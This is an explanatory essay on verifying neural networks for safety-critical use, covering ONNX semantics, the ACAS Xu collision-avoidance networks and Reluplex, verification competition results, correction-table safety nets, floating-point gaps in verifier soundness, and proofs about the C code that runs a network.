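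People who build verifiers have the same problem. They use a language called VNN-LIB to state the property that a tool should prove about a network, and they keep the network in a separate ONNX file. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) points out that ONNX has no formal semantics, or exact mathematical definition of what a file computes. Users of the first version of VNN-LIB also could not state which number format a tool should assume. The new version adds number formats and lists the definitions that any network format must supply, such as the set of values each number type can hold. The language is now precise, but the precision of a question about a particular ONNX file still depends on the definitions supplied for ONNX.

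A working group called SONNX (Safe ONNX), formed in 2024, is trying to write those definitions for a subset of ONNX. Its members include Airbus, Thales, ONERA and the software company Critical Software. Jenn writes in *SONNX* that the group wants to meet industrial and safety requirements without diverging from the ONNX standard.

In the group's published code, SONNX's *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, each operator has a document that explains it in words, defines it mathematically and gives examples. The researchers then write a formal version in Why3, a language for stating and proving properties of programs, with an abstract part for the mathematics and a concrete part for the data structures and steps of a real program. They prove that the two parts agree and extract C code from the concrete part.

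This would give engineers a reference program for testing faster implementations, a use that Critical Software's *Dependable AI* proposes. A manufacturer could run its own version of an operator beside the reference and compare their outputs, just as a bound check could have compared Claude's approximate top-k with the exact one. The reference code would still have to go through a compiler.

The work is incomplete, since the published proofs cover only some of the 193 operators that *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) counted in ONNX. Conferences in 2026 accepted two papers from the group, one on operators and the other on the graphs that connect them. Roy and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the group had announced no release date for its definitions. A workshop on ONNX in critical systems is due in Toulouse on 10 December 2026, according to IRT Saint Exupéry's *ONNX and Critical Systems* (2026).

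## Collision avoidance: a neural network checked against a complete table

Valot and colleagues could compare their weight estimator with the trained model only on sample inputs, because nobody can list every input a helicopter will produce. Engineers do have such a list for collision avoidance, because they computed a table of the best advice for an aircraft at risk of colliding with another. The table was too large for onboard computers, so researchers trained small neural networks to reproduce it. They can check these networks against the table entry by entry.

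### The table and the networks that replace it

Large airliners must carry a collision warning system called TCAS, which engineers developed after a series of midair collisions. Its planned successor is a family of systems called ACAS X. The version for airliners, ACAS Xa, tells pilots to climb or descend, and the version for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, also advises turns.

The designers of ACAS X model an encounter as a *Markov decision process*, in which each piece of advice leads to several possible next situations with known probabilities. A computer works out a score Q for every piece of advice a in every situation s. In the textbook form,

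Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′).

R is an immediate reward or penalty, such as a large penalty for a near-collision and a small one for a needless alert. P is the probability that situation s′ comes next, and the maximum is over the advice a′ available there. In flight, the system looks up the current situation and gives the advice with the best score. The horizontal version has five choices: clear of conflict, a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), and a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second).

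Seven variables describe a horizontal situation: the distance to the other aircraft (the *intruder*), its direction, its heading, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advice. A table with 20 values for each of the first six variables and five for the last would have 320 million rows. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026), a study from the German Aerospace Center, puts the raw output for ACAS X at hundreds of gigabytes. The horizontal table still exceeds 2 gigabytes after being reduced by a factor of about 180. A computer would need at least 4 GiB (about 4.3 gigabytes) of memory to use it, and a recent flight management computer has 512 megabytes.

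*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes the proposed replacement, an array of 45 networks, one for each combination of the five possible previous pieces of advice and nine values of the time until loss of vertical separation. Each network takes the other five quantities as input, passes them through six layers of 50 units and produces five scores. Each has about 13,300 adjustable numbers, and all 45 networks fit in less than 3 megabytes.

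The table specifies the right answer at every point on its grid, whereas most learned components have no such specification for their inputs. Matching the table does not show that the advice is good, because a perfect copy would repeat any mistake the designers made in choosing the penalties or probabilities. A network also gives advice for situations between the grid points, where it could behave in ways that comparison with the table would not reveal. Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, which Katz and colleagues considered insufficient for networks with a continuous range of inputs.

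### Proving a property with Reluplex

Katz and colleagues built Reluplex, a tool that can prove a property for every input in a region, including inputs between grid points. The user gives an interval for each input and describes a forbidden output. The tool then searches those intervals for an input that produces it. If it finds one, that input is a counterexample to the property. If it shows that none exists, it has proved the property.

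The difficulty comes from the *rectified linear units*, or ReLUs, which compute max(0, x). Each unit outputs x if x is positive and zero otherwise. Once one of these two cases is fixed for every unit, the whole network is a linear formula that standard methods can solve quickly.

The altered collision warning from the discussion of aircraft rules is small enough to check by hand:

h₁ = max(0, 2v − g)
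h₂ = max(0, v − g)
y = h₁ − 4h₂

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that the alarm always sounds (y > 0) for speeds of 18 to 22 metres per second and gaps of 15 to 25 metres. Over this region, 2v − g is at least 36 − 25 = 11, so the first unit is always in its positive case. The second unit's input, v − g, can lie anywhere from −7 to 7. Simple bounds give only y ≥ 11 − 4 × 7 = −17, which settles nothing, so the search splits on the second unit:

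- If v ≤ g, then h₂ = 0 and y = 2v − g, which is at least 11.
- If v ≥ g, then y = (2v − g) − 4(v − g) = 3g − 2v, which is at least 45 − 44 = 1.

The score is positive in both cases, which proves the property for infinitely many inputs. If the engineer extends the region down to gaps of 5 metres, the second case allows 3g − 2v to be negative. The search can then return a gap of 10 metres at 20 metres per second, where the alarm fails to sound, a failure the two branch tests had missed.

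Each undecided unit can double the number of cases. For the 300 units of an ACAS Xu network, the worst case is 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that avoids such growth on every network. Reluplex reduces the work by delaying the splits into cases. It extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities, and treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables that may temporarily violate the ReLU's rule. It repairs these violations one by one and splits a unit into two cases only after five repairs. It also repeatedly narrows the range of each variable, which can settle other units without a split. Often, splitting about 10% of the units settled all the rest.

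Katz and colleagues tested ten properties. These are five of them:

| Property | Networks tested | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the network never advises "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 7.8 hours |
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold (here low scores are better) | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
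| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is a strong right turn | 1 | Proved | 5.4 hours |
| If the vertical separation is large, the network never advises a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was a weak left turn, the advice is that turn again or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False | 11.1 hours |

The full definitions give exact intervals for each input. The counterexample to the last property was an input for which the network disagreed with the table. Simulations had already shown this discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

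Another property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advice when the intruder is distant and slow. It failed on 35 networks but led to no repairs. The researchers later judged the violations acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advice. The property was at fault, which supports Leveson's warning about requirements. Comparing the networks with the table avoids this problem because nobody has to guess which general rules the table obeys.

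Verification also takes longer as the region grows. In a test of whether small changes to an input could alter the advice, Reluplex took 6 seconds for changes of up to 0.01 around one point and about four hours for changes of up to 0.1. On eight simple questions about these networks, with a limit of four hours each, Reluplex solved all eight and the best general-purpose solver solved three. Reluplex is fast partly because it uses floating-point arithmetic, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards against rounding errors do not guarantee soundness.

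### Verifiers in 2026

Proofs that took hours in 2017 now take seconds. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 tools on shared problems. One set has 186 problems based on the ten ACAS Xu properties, with the first four applied to all 45 networks. Each problem had a time limit of 116 seconds. Three tools solved all 186, proving the property in 139 and finding a counterexample in 47. One of them, PyRAT, took less than three seconds on each of the first 45 problems, which correspond to the threshold property in the table above. Reluplex had averaged 2.7 hours on the 41 networks it could solve. Some of the gain comes from hardware, since PyRAT ran on a machine with a modern GPU.

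The best tools still work with bounds and cases. They calculate limits on the outputs for many regions at once on a GPU, and split a region or a unit when the limits are too loose to give an answer. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had these results:

| Networks | Adjustable numbers per network | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13 thousand | 186 | 100% |
| VGGNet16, photographs | 138 million | 18 | 100% |
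| TinyImageNet, small photographs | 3.6 million | 200 | 88.5% |
| Small vision transformers | 68 to 76 thousand | 200 | 61.5% |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 80% |

Network size alone is a poor predictor of how hard a verification problem is. Some VGGNet16 problems allow only one pixel to change, which leaves few units undecided. The TinyImageNet and transformer sets exclude problems that a simple method could solve. α,β-CROWN solved 36 traffic-sign problems, all of which had counterexamples, and no tool proved any traffic-sign network robust.

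The verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers marked wrong, often because the tool supplied no valid counterexample. NeuralSAT had 94 such answers, nnenum had 58 and the winner had one. Vibecheck, which came second, had none, although its developers had used Claude Code to write it in two months.

Some errors in a verification tool would be hard to notice. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, while no other tool reported more than 123. The people who set those problems had removed most cases with known counterexamples, so a faulty tool that always answered "proved" would have received the same score. ACT's proofs may be correct, but its score can't confirm that they are. The organisers hope eventually to require each tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check. Anyone who relies on a verifier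 for certification would need either such a proof or other evidence that the tool is sound.

### Whether the aircraft avoid each other

A proof about one answer is not enough to establish whether two aircraft will collide, because each piece of advice affects where the aircraft go and which network produces the next advice. A *closed-loop* analysis therefore tracks the aircraft's motion and the networks' advice together.

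Closed-loop safety results differ by system. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) introduced HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS, two open-source models inspired by early versions of ACAS X, and verified the closed-loop safety of both. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) noted that nobody had proved that the 45 networks imitating the ACAS Xu table prevent collisions from every starting position. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) then concluded from a closed-loop analysis that these networks are unsafe. A network can satisfy many properties of its individual outputs and still be unsafe over a whole encounter.

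### Storing the mistakes

A *safety net* corrects the network's departures from the table. Christensen and colleagues build one as follows:

1. Run every situation in the table through the network.
2. Compare the network's advice with the table's.
3. Wherever they differ, store the table's advice in a smaller correction table.
4. In flight, round the situation to the nearest grid point and look for it in the correction table. If it is there, give the stored advice. Otherwise, use the network.

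Christensen and colleagues trained and tested their networks on the same complete table because they wanted the networks to memorise it. They also trained the networks to pick the best advice rather than reproduce every score, which typically cut the share of mistakes in smaller networks by a factor of ten or more.

They applied the method to HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS, which they call HCAS and VCAS:

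| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the correction tables | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

HCAS has about 2.15 million grid points, and the networks are wrong at roughly 7,500 of them. VCAS has 36.5 million, with roughly 810,000 mistakes. The correction tables make up 99.4% of the total size of VCAS, largely because each stored mistake takes about 280 bytes. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would reduce the total size to about 20 MiB.

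A network with more mistakes needs a larger correction table, but the combined system still agrees with the full table at every grid point. Christensen and colleagues argue that this meets several of EASA's objectives, including the one on generalisation bounds. Because they checked every permitted input on the grid, they say the generalisation gap is exactly zero.

### The size comparison

Christensen and colleagues compare their totals with the 4 GiB that a pure table for ACAS X would need, and find the HCAS system almost a thousand times smaller and the VCAS system about 18 times smaller. But HCAS and VCAS are much simpler than the systems whose tables need 4 GiB. HCAS fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second (about 118 knots), while the ACAS Xu standard covers speeds up to 600 knots. HCAS also leaves out distances beyond 56,000 feet, although the standard requires tracking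 aircraft approaching head-on from about 85,000 feet.

A fairer comparison is with a plain table for the same simplified model. The safety net gives only the best advice for the nearest grid point, which fits in one byte. Because the grid is fixed, each byte's position identifies its situation, so the table doesn't need to store coordinates. Such a table would take 2.05 MiB for HCAS and 34.8 MiB for VCAS. Both are smaller than the published safety nets and would need no neural network. The compact format could bring VCAS below 34.8 MiB, but the plain table could also shrink by half, because nine possible pieces of advice fit in four bits.

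The method might still save memory on a real system. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a grid over the full range of ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion points per network, so each plain table would take more than a gigabyte. Nobody has shown how many mistakes a small network would make on such a grid. Christensen and colleagues also warn that a production version would be considerably larger than theirs and that the sizes they report are not estimates for certified ACAS X.

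### Between the grid points

Real aircraft are almost never exactly at a grid point. The HCAS grid has a value for the intruder's direction every 9 degrees, so rounding can change the direction by up to 4.5 degrees. At a distance of 21,000 feet, that shifts the intruder's position sideways by up to about 1,650 feet. The guarantee does not cover whether the advice for the rounded position suits the real one.

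Rounding also departs from the original design, which *interpolates*, or blends, the scores of neighbouring grid points. Suppose "clear of conflict" scores 0.9 and a left turn scores 0.8 at one point, and they score 0.2 and 0.6 at the next. For an aircraft 40% of the way from the first point to the second, interpolation gives 0.62 for "clear of conflict" and 0.72 for the turn, so the original system would advise the turn. The safety net would use the scores at the first point, which is closer, and advise "clear of conflict", even though both systems agree with the table at both points.

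The first safety net had a stronger guarantee in this respect. Christensen and colleagues recount that in 2021 Damour and colleagues divided the situations into 304,000 three-dimensional boxes, with boundaries at the table's grid values. For each box, they tried to prove that the network's advice was consistent with the table at every point inside. They checked the boxes first with a fast tool called DeepPoly, then used the solvers Reluplex and Planet on those it could not decide. The safety net stored the table's entries for any box without a proof.

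That version covered continuous regions, but only for aircraft at the same altitude and at fixed speeds. The network agreed with the table in about 95% of cases, and the stored corrections took 162 kilobytes in one design and 39 in the other. Christensen and colleagues give the size of the networks as 122 and 218 megabytes. These sizes are hard to reconcile with that of the 45 earlier networks, which also had 50 units per layer and together took up 3 megabytes.

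### Repeating the sweep on the aircraft's computer

Sweeping the grid tests a running program, whereas a proof about a box of inputs usually concerns the mathematical network. Christensen and colleagues also count their sweep as evidence for EASA's objectives on the deployed model, although they report timings only from a workstation with a desktop processor and a gaming GPU. If the flight computer added numbers in a different order, the two best scores at some grid point could swap places, and the aircraft would give the wrong advice. The correction table would not contain that point, because the workstation would have recorded it as correct. Stored corrections would not have this problem, because they come directly from the complete table.

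The sweep should therefore be repeated with the final program on the final hardware, which would take little computing time for the simplified models. At the average times measured on the workstation's processor, a full sweep takes about 43 seconds for HCAS (20.2 millionths of a second per situation) and 28 minutes for VCAS (46.4 millionths). On a flight computer 100 times slower, these sweeps would take about 72 minutes and two days. For a full ACAS Xu grid, the same computer would need about 28 days per network, though several identical computers could share the work.

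Rounding the sensor readings to a grid leaves the network only a few million possible inputs, so testing all of them is practical, unlike for the multiplier with 2⁵⁴ possible inputs for which Dijkstra dismissed exhaustive testing. If the hardware always gives the same output for the same input, running every input on it proves that the network matches the table at every grid point, without any assumptions about floating-point arithmetic. Engineers would still have to check the rounding code, because an error there would make the system look up the wrong situation.

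ACAS X updates its advice once a second, and the published average times are far shorter than that. However, an average over 5,000 samples per network does not give the worst-case execution time, so it cannot show whether the system would always respond in time.

None of these papers reports a neural version of ACAS X in service. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) said the FAA was exploring an ACAS Xu design with 45 networks. Eight years later, Christensen and colleagues still describe HCAS and VCAS as proofs of concept and present their safety nets as a step towards a system that regulators could certify.

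## Verified image classifiers whose guarantees fail in deployment

Christensen and colleagues could check every input to their networks because rounding the sensor readings left only a few million. Image classifiers have too many possible inputs for this. Even at the small size often used for handwritten digits, 28 × 28 pixels with 256 shades of grey, there are 256⁷⁸⁴ possible images, or about 10¹⁸⁸⁸. A guarantee about an image classifier must therefore come from a proof, and most of these proofs assume exact arithmetic. *No Soundness in the Real World*, a 2025 paper by Attila Szász, Balázs Bánhelyi and Márk Jelasity, describes classifiers that can pass verification and then mislabel almost every image in some deployment environments.

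### Proving that a label cannot change

The usual robustness claim about an image classifier is that no small change to an image alters its label, the one with the highest score. For an image x with label c, and a largest permitted change of ε per pixel, the claim is:

for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε at every pixel i, f_c(x′) > f_j(x′) for every other label j,

where f_j is the score for label j.

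*Interval bound propagation* is a simple way to prove that a classifier still chooses label c when each pixel changes by at most ε. It gives each pixel the interval from xᵢ − ε to xᵢ + ε, then calculates lower and upper bounds on the value of each unit, layer by layer. For a weighted sum, the lower bound uses the low ends of inputs with positive weights and the high ends of inputs with negative weights, and the upper bound uses the opposite ends. The proof succeeds if the lower bound on the score for c is above the upper bound on the score for every other label.

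The original collision warning is a classifier with two labels, alarm and no alarm, so the same method works on it. Suppose the gap is between 29 and 31 metres and the closing speed between 19 and 21 metres per second:

- 2v − g lies between 38 − 31 = 7 and 42 − 29 = 13, and so does h₁.
- g − v lies between 29 − 21 = 8 and 31 − 19 = 12, and so does h₂.
- y = h₁ − 0.5h₂ lies between 7 − 6 = 1 and 13 − 4 = 9.

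The score is positive throughout, so the alarm always sounds. In other networks the intervals are often much wider than the true range, because the method lets each unit reach its extremes independently of the others. This extra width can prevent the method from proving a true property, but it cannot make the method prove a false one. For the altered collision warning, the method gave a lower bound of −17, although the score never fell below 1 in that region.

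A verifier's own calculations also have rounding errors. To ensure that each computed interval still contains the exact result, a verifier can round every lower limit down and every upper limit up. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, notes that PyRAT rounds this way. α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 verification competition, assumes real arithmetic both in the network and in its own calculations.

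### The same claim on a real machine

A deployed model's scores depend on its *environment*: the number format, the order of the additions and anything else in the hardware and software that affects the numbers. If fᵉ is the function that the program computes in environment e, the robustness claim becomes:

for every permitted x′ and every environment e in which the model may run, fᵉ_c(x′) > fᵉ_j(x′) for every other label j.

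Szász and colleagues call a verifier *theoretically sound* if its bounds always contain the exact output, and *practically sound* if its bounds always contain the deployed program's output, even when the order of operations varies from run to run. They prove that interval bounds and their variants can be theoretically sound without being practically sound.

In a set of slides, Szász (2025) illustrates the problem by computing one sum in several orders. The numbers match 2⁵³ + 1 + 1 in double precision, which can store only even integers just above 2⁵³. The exact value is 2⁵³ + 2.

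| Order of addition | Machine result | Interval rounded outwards |
|---|---|---|
| (2⁵³ + 1) + 1 | 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ to 2⁵³ + 4 |
| 2⁵³ + (1 + 1) | 2⁵³ + 2 | exactly 2⁵³ + 2 |

When the machine starts with the large number, it loses both 1s, just as single precision lost the 1 in 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, but it doesn't need to round anything if it adds the small numbers first. Both intervals contain the exact value, so a verifier could use either order and be theoretically sound. But if the verifier adds the small numbers first and the deployed program starts with the large one, the verifier proves that the sum is greater than 2⁵³ + 1, while the program outputs 2⁵³.

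A verifier avoids this if it uses the machine's order of operations and number format. If the two numbers the machine adds lie within the verifier's intervals, their exact sum lies between the sum of the low ends and the sum of the high ends. The verifier rounds the low sum down and the high sum up, so the machine's result, rounded to the nearest storable number, stays inside the interval at every step.

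The argument fails if the verifier and the deployed program use different floating-point formats. For 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, a verifier working in double precision gets an interval that contains only 1, but a program working in single precision outputs 0. The verifier's higher precision tightens its bounds around the exact answer, which can leave the program's answer outside them.

A verifier also cannot reproduce the order in which a deployed classifier adds numbers if that order is unknown. Ten numbers can be added in pairs in 34,459,425 different ways, and one unit in the first layer of a digit classifier may add 784 products, so trying every order is infeasible. Szász and colleagues argue that practical soundness is computationally much harder to achieve than theoretical soundness.

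### Classifiers that react to their environment

To test existing verifiers, Szász and colleagues built digit classifiers whose behaviour depends on the precision or order of the arithmetic. The classifiers' accuracy was 98.11% in some settings and 0.11% in others. Random guessing among ten digits would be right about 10% of the time, so a network with 0.11% accuracy is systematically wrong. In one case, increasing the number of images processed together (the *batch size*) from 1 to 10 was enough to cause the drop.

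Batch size can change the numerical result for an image, even though the calculation for one image doesn't involve the others. Software libraries contain several routines for the same multiplication, and these can add the products in different orders. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) reports that Schlögl and colleagues traced numerical deviations to *auto-tuning*, in which the software times several routines just before inference and picks the fastest for the hardware and the shape of the input, which includes the batch size.

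Szász and colleagues ran ten verifier configurations (tools with particular settings) on these networks. All ten missed the networks that react to precision and the hardest of the cases that depend on order. The precision result matters in practice because developers often move a model to a smaller number format to save memory. The hardest ordering case reveals a gap in the verifiers' guarantee, but it never triggered in any environment that Szász and colleagues tried.

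Szász concludes in a set of slides that no existing neural network verifier is sound for floating-point arithmetic. Murray disagrees and names several exceptions, including ERAN, a tool from ETH Zürich. They may mean different things by soundness, since Murray assumes that the machine follows standard rounding rules, whereas Szász and colleagues consider whatever the deployed environment does. Even so, ERAN's single-precision mode had little practical value, because on four of five image models it certified at most 0.02% of the test images that the model also labelled correctly.

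### How far ordinary networks drift

One objection is that nobody would produce such a classifier by accident. Szász and colleagues concede that their networks are easy to spot. The helicopter weight estimator is an ordinary network, and its estimates changed by less than a millionth when it moved to its flight processor. Other experiments with less artificial networks or images help show how much of the danger depends on manipulation.

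In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) changed the input images rather than the weights. They trained networks on digits and small photographs in the usual way and checked them with MIPVerify, which, like Reluplex, searches for a proof or a counterexample. They dimmed each test image until MIPVerify could only just prove it robust, then searched for a nearby image that the running program labelled differently. They tried 64 images on each of five implementations of the network and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. They succeeded in 32 of the 64 cases that used the Winograd algorithm, which is faster but rounds less accurately, and in 50 of the 256 cases that used the other four implementations.

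Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, later found violations of the guarantees for unaltered test images, so dimming the images was not essential. Murray attributes these violations to rounding in the certifier's computation, which made its certified regions too large. Murray also describes networks, built by Zombori and colleagues in 2021, that a verifier certified as robust even though certain inputs could trigger hidden behaviour.

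The best comparison of ordinary and manipulated networks comes from Murray, who tested a certifier with unusually strong guarantees. Tobler and colleagues had formally verified the certifier itself, and it works with exact fractions. It calculates a *Lipschitz constant* L, a limit on how much the winning label's lead over another label can change for each unit of change in the image. The collision warning's figure of 1.5 per metre was a limit of the same type. If the lead is m and the image moves by at most ε, measured as a straight-line distance over all the pixels, the label is safe when

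m > Lε.

L is usually larger than the network's actual sensitivity near a particular image, but Murray found that this slack does not always absorb the network's rounding errors. On three ordinary models, a search found certified images with a differently labelled neighbour inside the certified distance. However, these distances were between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, far smaller than the 0.141 to 0.3 that people normally certify for these models.

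Murray then searched around the test images at the normal distances and repeated the search on versions of the models with altered weights. The alteration made the rounding errors about a million times larger but left the Lipschitz constants unchanged.

| Images | Certified distance | False certificates found, ordinary model | False certificates found, altered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.3 | 0 | 24 |
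| Clothing | 0.25 | 0 | 204 |
| Small photographs | 0.141 | 0 | 370 |

These counts are minimums because the search can miss examples. But it found none among thousands of certified images for the ordinary models, which supports the objection for networks and distances like these. The altered digit model had the same kind of certificate as the original and almost the same accuracy (98.33% versus 98.40%). A certifier that models only exact arithmetic cannot distinguish between the two.

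Some unmodified models give different outputs far more often between set-ups. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment*, ran HuatuoGPT2-7B, a medical language model, in a standard set-up and then on two GPUs with different serving software. Its outputs differed on 12,409 of 48,622 medical exam questions, or 25.5%. One changed token can alter everything a language model generates after it, which cannot happen in a classifier that makes a single choice. Wang and colleagues do not report how often the outputs differed when the same set-up ran twice, so it is hard to tell how much of the 25.5% came from the change of set-up.

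Their image classifiers behaved more like Murray's ordinary models. The researchers had to search for small changes to each image that made the two set-ups disagree, and found them for 21% to 43% of the images. When they ran only the most sensitive layers in higher precision, the search succeeded for at most 1% of images on two GPUs. This remedy was less reliable for models that combine images and language. For one of these, the search still had an 86% success rate with one type of serving software.

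### When the supplier is not trusted

The experiments on manipulated networks matter most when someone other than the user chose the weights. A manufacturer might buy a finished network and accept it because a verifier certified it as robust. Jia and Rinard describe this situation and warn that an attacker could manipulate the network so that the verifier misses its weaknesses. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) shows that a supplier could make common vision models label a chosen image differently on different GPUs, although ordinary deviations between GPUs rarely change a label.

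Rerunning the test data on the deployed model, as EASA requires, would expose the classifier that scored 0.11% if the test used the finished product's batch size. A program could pass a test at batch size 1 and later fail at batch size 10. The rerun would not expose Murray's altered digit model, because its accuracy is only 0.07 percentage points below the original's. Finding that model's false certificates required searching for specific pairs of images.

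A safety margin is justified only if someone has calculated how large the rounding errors can be. Jia and Rinard reject the approach of, for instance, proving robustness for changes of up to 0.1 and promising it only up to 0.09999, because nothing limits the error to the size of the margin, and an attacker can enlarge the error by rescaling the network's scores.

### Adding rounding errors to the proof

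Murray makes this calculation without listing the possible orders of addition. A classical result limits the error of a sum of n numbers to

((1 + u)ⁿ⁻¹ − 1) × (the sum of their absolute values),

where u is the largest relative error of one rounding, 2⁻²⁴ in single precision and 2⁻⁵³ in double. The limit holds for every order. For 2⁵³ + 1 + 1, it comes to just over 2, so every possible result lies between about 2⁵³ and 2⁵³ + 4. This range includes the result that the verifier with the single-point interval missed.

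For a network, Murray adds up the errors layer by layer, including those that each layer inherits from the one before. The certificate compares two runs of the program, one on the original image and one on a changed image, and each has its own rounding error. The condition becomes

m − Lε − E₁ − E₂ > 0,

where m is now the lead that the program itself computes, E₁ is the error limit for the original image and E₂ is the limit for every image within the certified distance. Suppose a label leads by 5 and a permitted change could reduce this by 3. With error limits of 0.001 each, 1.998 remains and the certificate stands. With error limits of 1.5 each, the total is −1 and the certifier refuses.

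Murray's certifier rejected every false certificate in the earlier experiments, and at the normal distances it certified nothing for the altered models. It takes a few milliseconds per image on a laptop. The number of certificates lost depends on the task. The share of test images that the model labelled correctly and the certifier approved fell from 95.40% to 95.17% for digits, from 79.54% to 78.47% for clothing, and from 35.95% to 16.96% for small photographs. Running the model in double precision before deployment and measuring how far the single-precision version departs from it gives tighter limits, which raised the figure for photographs to 27.52%.

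In 16-bit floating point, the certifier approves nothing. With u = 2⁻¹¹, a unit with 3,072 inputs, as in the photograph model, could have an error about 3.5 times the sum of the absolute values. The actual error would normally be far smaller, but the proof has to allow for the worst case. The method is therefore least useful for small formats, which have the largest rounding errors and are common on embedded hardware.

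Murray proved the theory in Rocq, a program that checks each step of a proof, but the certifier is a separate Python program that nobody has formally verified. The theory also assumes standard rounding and does not yet cover fused operations or hardware-specific routines, such as those for the matrix units in NVIDIA chips. Another approach is to prove properties of the C code that runs the network.

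### Fixed-point numbers and fixed orders

Using *fixed-point arithmetic* can remove the effect of addition order instead of bounding it. The program stores each number as an integer multiple of an agreed unit, for example 1.25 as 125 hundredths, and integers have the same sum in any order. The proof must still show that the sums stay within range, since an overflow like the one on Ariane 5 would cause a much larger error than rounding does. Rescaling after a multiplication can also round the result, so the proof has to follow the deployed program's rounding rule.

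Jia and Rinard suggest a related method for hardware that uses floating-point numbers. If every input and weight in a layer is a multiple of 0.1, the exact sum of their products is a multiple of 0.01. As long as the floating-point error in the sum stays below 0.005, rounding to the nearest hundredth recovers the exact answer. The verifier and the deployed program then get the same result even if they add the products in different orders. The method requires a coarser network, and Jia and Rinard noted that researchers had done little work on training such networks to be robust and verifying their robustness.

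Developers can also keep floating-point numbers and fix the order of operations. Language-model services give different answers to the same question because changes in server load alter the batch size, according to an analysis by the company Thinking Machines Lab, quoted by the software blogger Willison (2025). The company released code for operations whose results do not depend on batch size, which addresses the kind of change that made a digit classifier fail between batches of 1 and 10.

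A fixed order of operations makes the verifier's task much easier, because its interval bounds need to follow only one sequence. But if that order differs from the one in the proof, a manipulated network will fail in the same way on every run. The certificate therefore has to specify the order and number format it covers, and moving to another chip or a new version of the software library can invalidate it.

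## Proving properties of the code that runs the network

Certificates for image classifiers can fail because they apply to a formula rather than to the program that the car or aircraft runs. Engineers can instead prove properties of the program itself. They convert the network into plain C, which fixes the order of the additions, and write the required property into the code as a check. A *software verifier*, a tool that developers already use on code such as device drivers, then tries to prove that no input can make the check fail.

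### A one-neuron program

Take a single unit that turns a closing speed v into a danger score:

score = v / (|v| + 1)

This function, SoftSign, maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. At 15 metres per second the score is 15/16, or 0.9375. A reasonable requirement is that a faster approach never gets a lower score. This is true in exact arithmetic, because for positive speeds the score equals 1 − 1/(v + 1), which rises with the speed v.

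A C program can state the requirement like this:

```
float score(float v) {
    return v / (fabsf(v) + 1.0f);
}

int main() {
    float slow = any_float();
    float fast = any_float();
    assume(0.0f <= slow && slow <= fast && fast <= 100.0f);
    assert(score(fast) >= score(slow));
}
```

Here `any_float` stands for a function that may return any single-precision number, and the verifier must consider them all. The `assume` line limits the check to speeds from 0 to 100, and the `assert` line states the property. Tools such as CBMC and ESBMC translate the program, including its rounding, into a logical formula. A solver then searches for values that break the assertion.

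*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives such a pair of values, 15 and about 15.00000286. Near 15, single-precision numbers are 2⁻²⁰ apart, and the second speed is three of these steps above the first. Adding 1 takes it past 16, where the spacing doubles. The exact sum, 16 + 3 × 2⁻²⁰, is midway between two storable numbers and rounds up to 16 + 4 × 2⁻²⁰. The denominator has grown by four steps and the numerator by three, so the score drops from 0.9375 to about 0.93749994. An alarm set to sound at 0.9375 would sound at 15 metres per second but not at the slightly higher speed.

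The engineer could fix the alarm or relax the requirement. The program rounds once in the addition and once in the division, so each score is within about 0.00000012 of its exact value. A higher speed therefore can't lower the score by more than about 0.00000024, so an assertion that allowed a drop of 0.000001 would be true.

A computer can also check a function of one single-precision input by trying all 2³² values, as Manino and colleagues did to establish the right answers for functions like this one. A second input raises the number of combinations to 2⁶⁴, which would take nearly 600 years to try at a billion a second, so larger programs need a proof.

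### Eight verifiers and 912 tasks

Manino and colleagues tested whether existing tools could produce such proofs reliably. Their benchmark, NeuroCodeBench 2.0, has 912 tasks, 305 more than the first version. The smallest tasks involve a single mathematical function, and the largest involve a network with about 170,000 parameters. Two open-source converters, onnx2c and keras2c, generated the C code for the complete networks.

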